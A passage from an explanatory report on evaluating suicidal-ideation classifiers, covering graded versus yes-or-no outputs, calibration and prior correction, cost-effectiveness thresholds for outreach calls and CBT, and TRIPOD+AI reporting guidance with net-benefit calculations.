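| Writer | Any ideation | Plan with intent | Response under the two thresholds |
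|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 98% | 1% | Follow up soon |
| Priya | 90% | 5% | Follow up soon |
| Jonas | 75% | 25% | Evaluate today |
| Tomas | 60% | 40% | Evaluate today |
| Ellen | 6% | 1% | Offer resources |

A yes-or-no model gives only the first column. If the service gave its appointments to the people with the highest scores in that column, it would see Mara and Priya, and the expected number of people with a plan among them would be 0.06. With the graded model, it would see Tomas and Jonas, and the expected number would be 0.65. Changing the cut-off on the first column wouldn't help, because any cut-off low enough to include Tomas also includes Mara and Priya.

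The example makes the difference unusually large. In the Lebanese helpline study, the more severe outcome was easier to identify, so in practice the two rankings would probably agree more often. The example also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, but current models often misjudge the exact level.

Thresholds set by weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false alarms work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people who score 20% are cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that such thresholds don't guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. A common cause of overconfidence is a training set with a much higher proportion of cases than real life, such as the Reddit dataset in which half the posts come from SuicideWatch.

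Elkan gives a correction for this, which amounts to multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of the real odds of a case to the odds in the training data. A score of 90% from an evenly balanced training set means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of a service's users have ideation, the real odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99 and the probability is about 8%. At a threshold of 10%, the service would act on the original score but not on the corrected one. The correction assumes that people with ideation write the same way on the service as in the training data, and that the same is true of people without it.

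### How accurate does a tool need to be?

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimated how accurate a tool must be to justify its cost. They simulated a program for adults with a primary care doctor in the United States that offered patients flagged as high risk either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment. They counted a program as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health.

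| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% (95% confidence interval 7–37%) | 36% (23–60%) |
| Positive predictive value needed, attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Positive predictive value needed, deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The calls can therefore be worth their cost even if more than 99 in 100 flagged people would not have attempted suicide. CBT needs about twice the positive predictive value, so the same model can be accurate enough for the calls but not for CBT. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's suicide risk, the positive predictive value needed for the calls stayed at about 0.8%, because that threshold depends on costs and not on how common cases are. The sensitivity needed changed from 34% to 8%.

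Three published models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity. All were accurate enough for the calls, but only the third was accurate enough for CBT. A "yes" to suicidal ideation might also be enough for the calls, since it had a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 96% outside psychiatric settings in the meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the figures come from very different kinds of study, but it supports using a yes-or-no output when the response is cheap.

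The estimates of benefit came mostly from people who had sought help at emergency departments, often after an attempt. Nobody had yet tested these interventions on primary care patients flagged by a model, so Ross and colleagues supported pilot projects but not large-scale use. They also left out possible harms such as stigma, for lack of data, and including them would raise the threshold. With a stricter limit of $50,000 per QALY, a model would need a sensitivity of 57% to justify the calls, which none of the three models reached.

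*Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues, 2022) modelled the use of a tool that estimates the probability of suicide within 12 months for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. In the model, patients above a 1% risk cut-off got a more intensive care plan. The estimated savings were £250 to £599 per person in England, with a gain of about 0.01 QALYs.

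About £400 of the larger saving of £599 comes from Botchway and colleagues' assumption that clinicians would put half of their patients on the intensive plan, which costs £1,615, without the tool and a quarter with it. The rest comes from assuming that an assessment costs £57 with the tool and £253 without it. On the same figures, the tool would cost more than usual care if clinicians without it put fewer than about 13% of patients on the intensive plan. They may well do so, since Botchway and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians had rated about nine in ten people who died by suicide as being at low or no immediate risk. The small health gain comes mainly from sparing people the side effects of treatment, not from preventing deaths.

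Neither study compared a graded output with a yes-or-no one. Cost-effectiveness also varies widely between interventions, from about $12,000 to $327,000 per QALY in *Economic evaluations of individual service and training interventions for self harm* (2025). Seyedsalehi and Fazel wrote in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) that they knew of no study that had measured how using a suicide prediction model affects patients.

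### What developers should keep and report

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives the current reporting guidance for medical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist replaced a 2015 version and applies to both traditional statistics and machine learning. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) covers most of what a developer of an ideation classifier should report, but it has two gaps.

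| What to keep or report | Why it matters | Does TRIPOD+AI ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers or grades, with dates | Others can apply a different cut-off later | It asks about merged categories in a model's inputs, but not in its outcome |
| Cut-off and time window behind "present" | Both can change who counts as a case, as the cut-off did in the Korean panel | Yes, as part of defining the outcome |
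| Sensitivity at each level of severity | A good overall figure can hide missed plans | Not explicitly |
| Results at several cut-offs | Services have different costs and responses | It asks for the thresholds and the reasons for them, and suggests decision curves |
| Calibration | Cost-based thresholds need accurate probabilities | Yes, including a plot |

Suppose a test set has 90 people with passive ideation and 10 with a plan, and a classifier finds 88 of the first group and 2 of the second. Its sensitivity is 90%, but it misses 8 of the 10 people with a plan. A developer who has only yes-or-no labels for training can still discover this if the test set has graded labels.

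*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* shows how to report results at several cut-offs. Flagging the 5% of patients with the highest scores would identify 37% of those who died by suicide within 30 days. Flagging 10% would identify 56%, and flagging 20% would identify 83%. About 1 in 260 flagged patients died by suicide in that period at the 5% cut-off, 1 in 330 at 10%, and 1 in 450 at 20%. A hospital could use these figures to choose a cut-off that suits its staffing and the care it can offer.

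Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of scores among cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit is

(true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ number of people,

where t is the threshold probability. In the outreach example, t is 1 in 300, so each needless call counts as 1/299 of a timely one. Before dividing by the number of questionnaires, calling after any positive answer scores 698 − 203,707 ÷ 299, or about 17. Calling only after the two most frequent answers scores 408 − 72,224 ÷ 299, or about 166. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so a service can look up the result for its own costs.

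Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on whether the expected score is best when a model gives the correct probabilities, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Only F1 failed both criteria, yet many of the benchmarks for grading suicidal ideation rely on it. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration, without which a service can't safely apply a threshold based on the consequences of mistakes to a model's scores.
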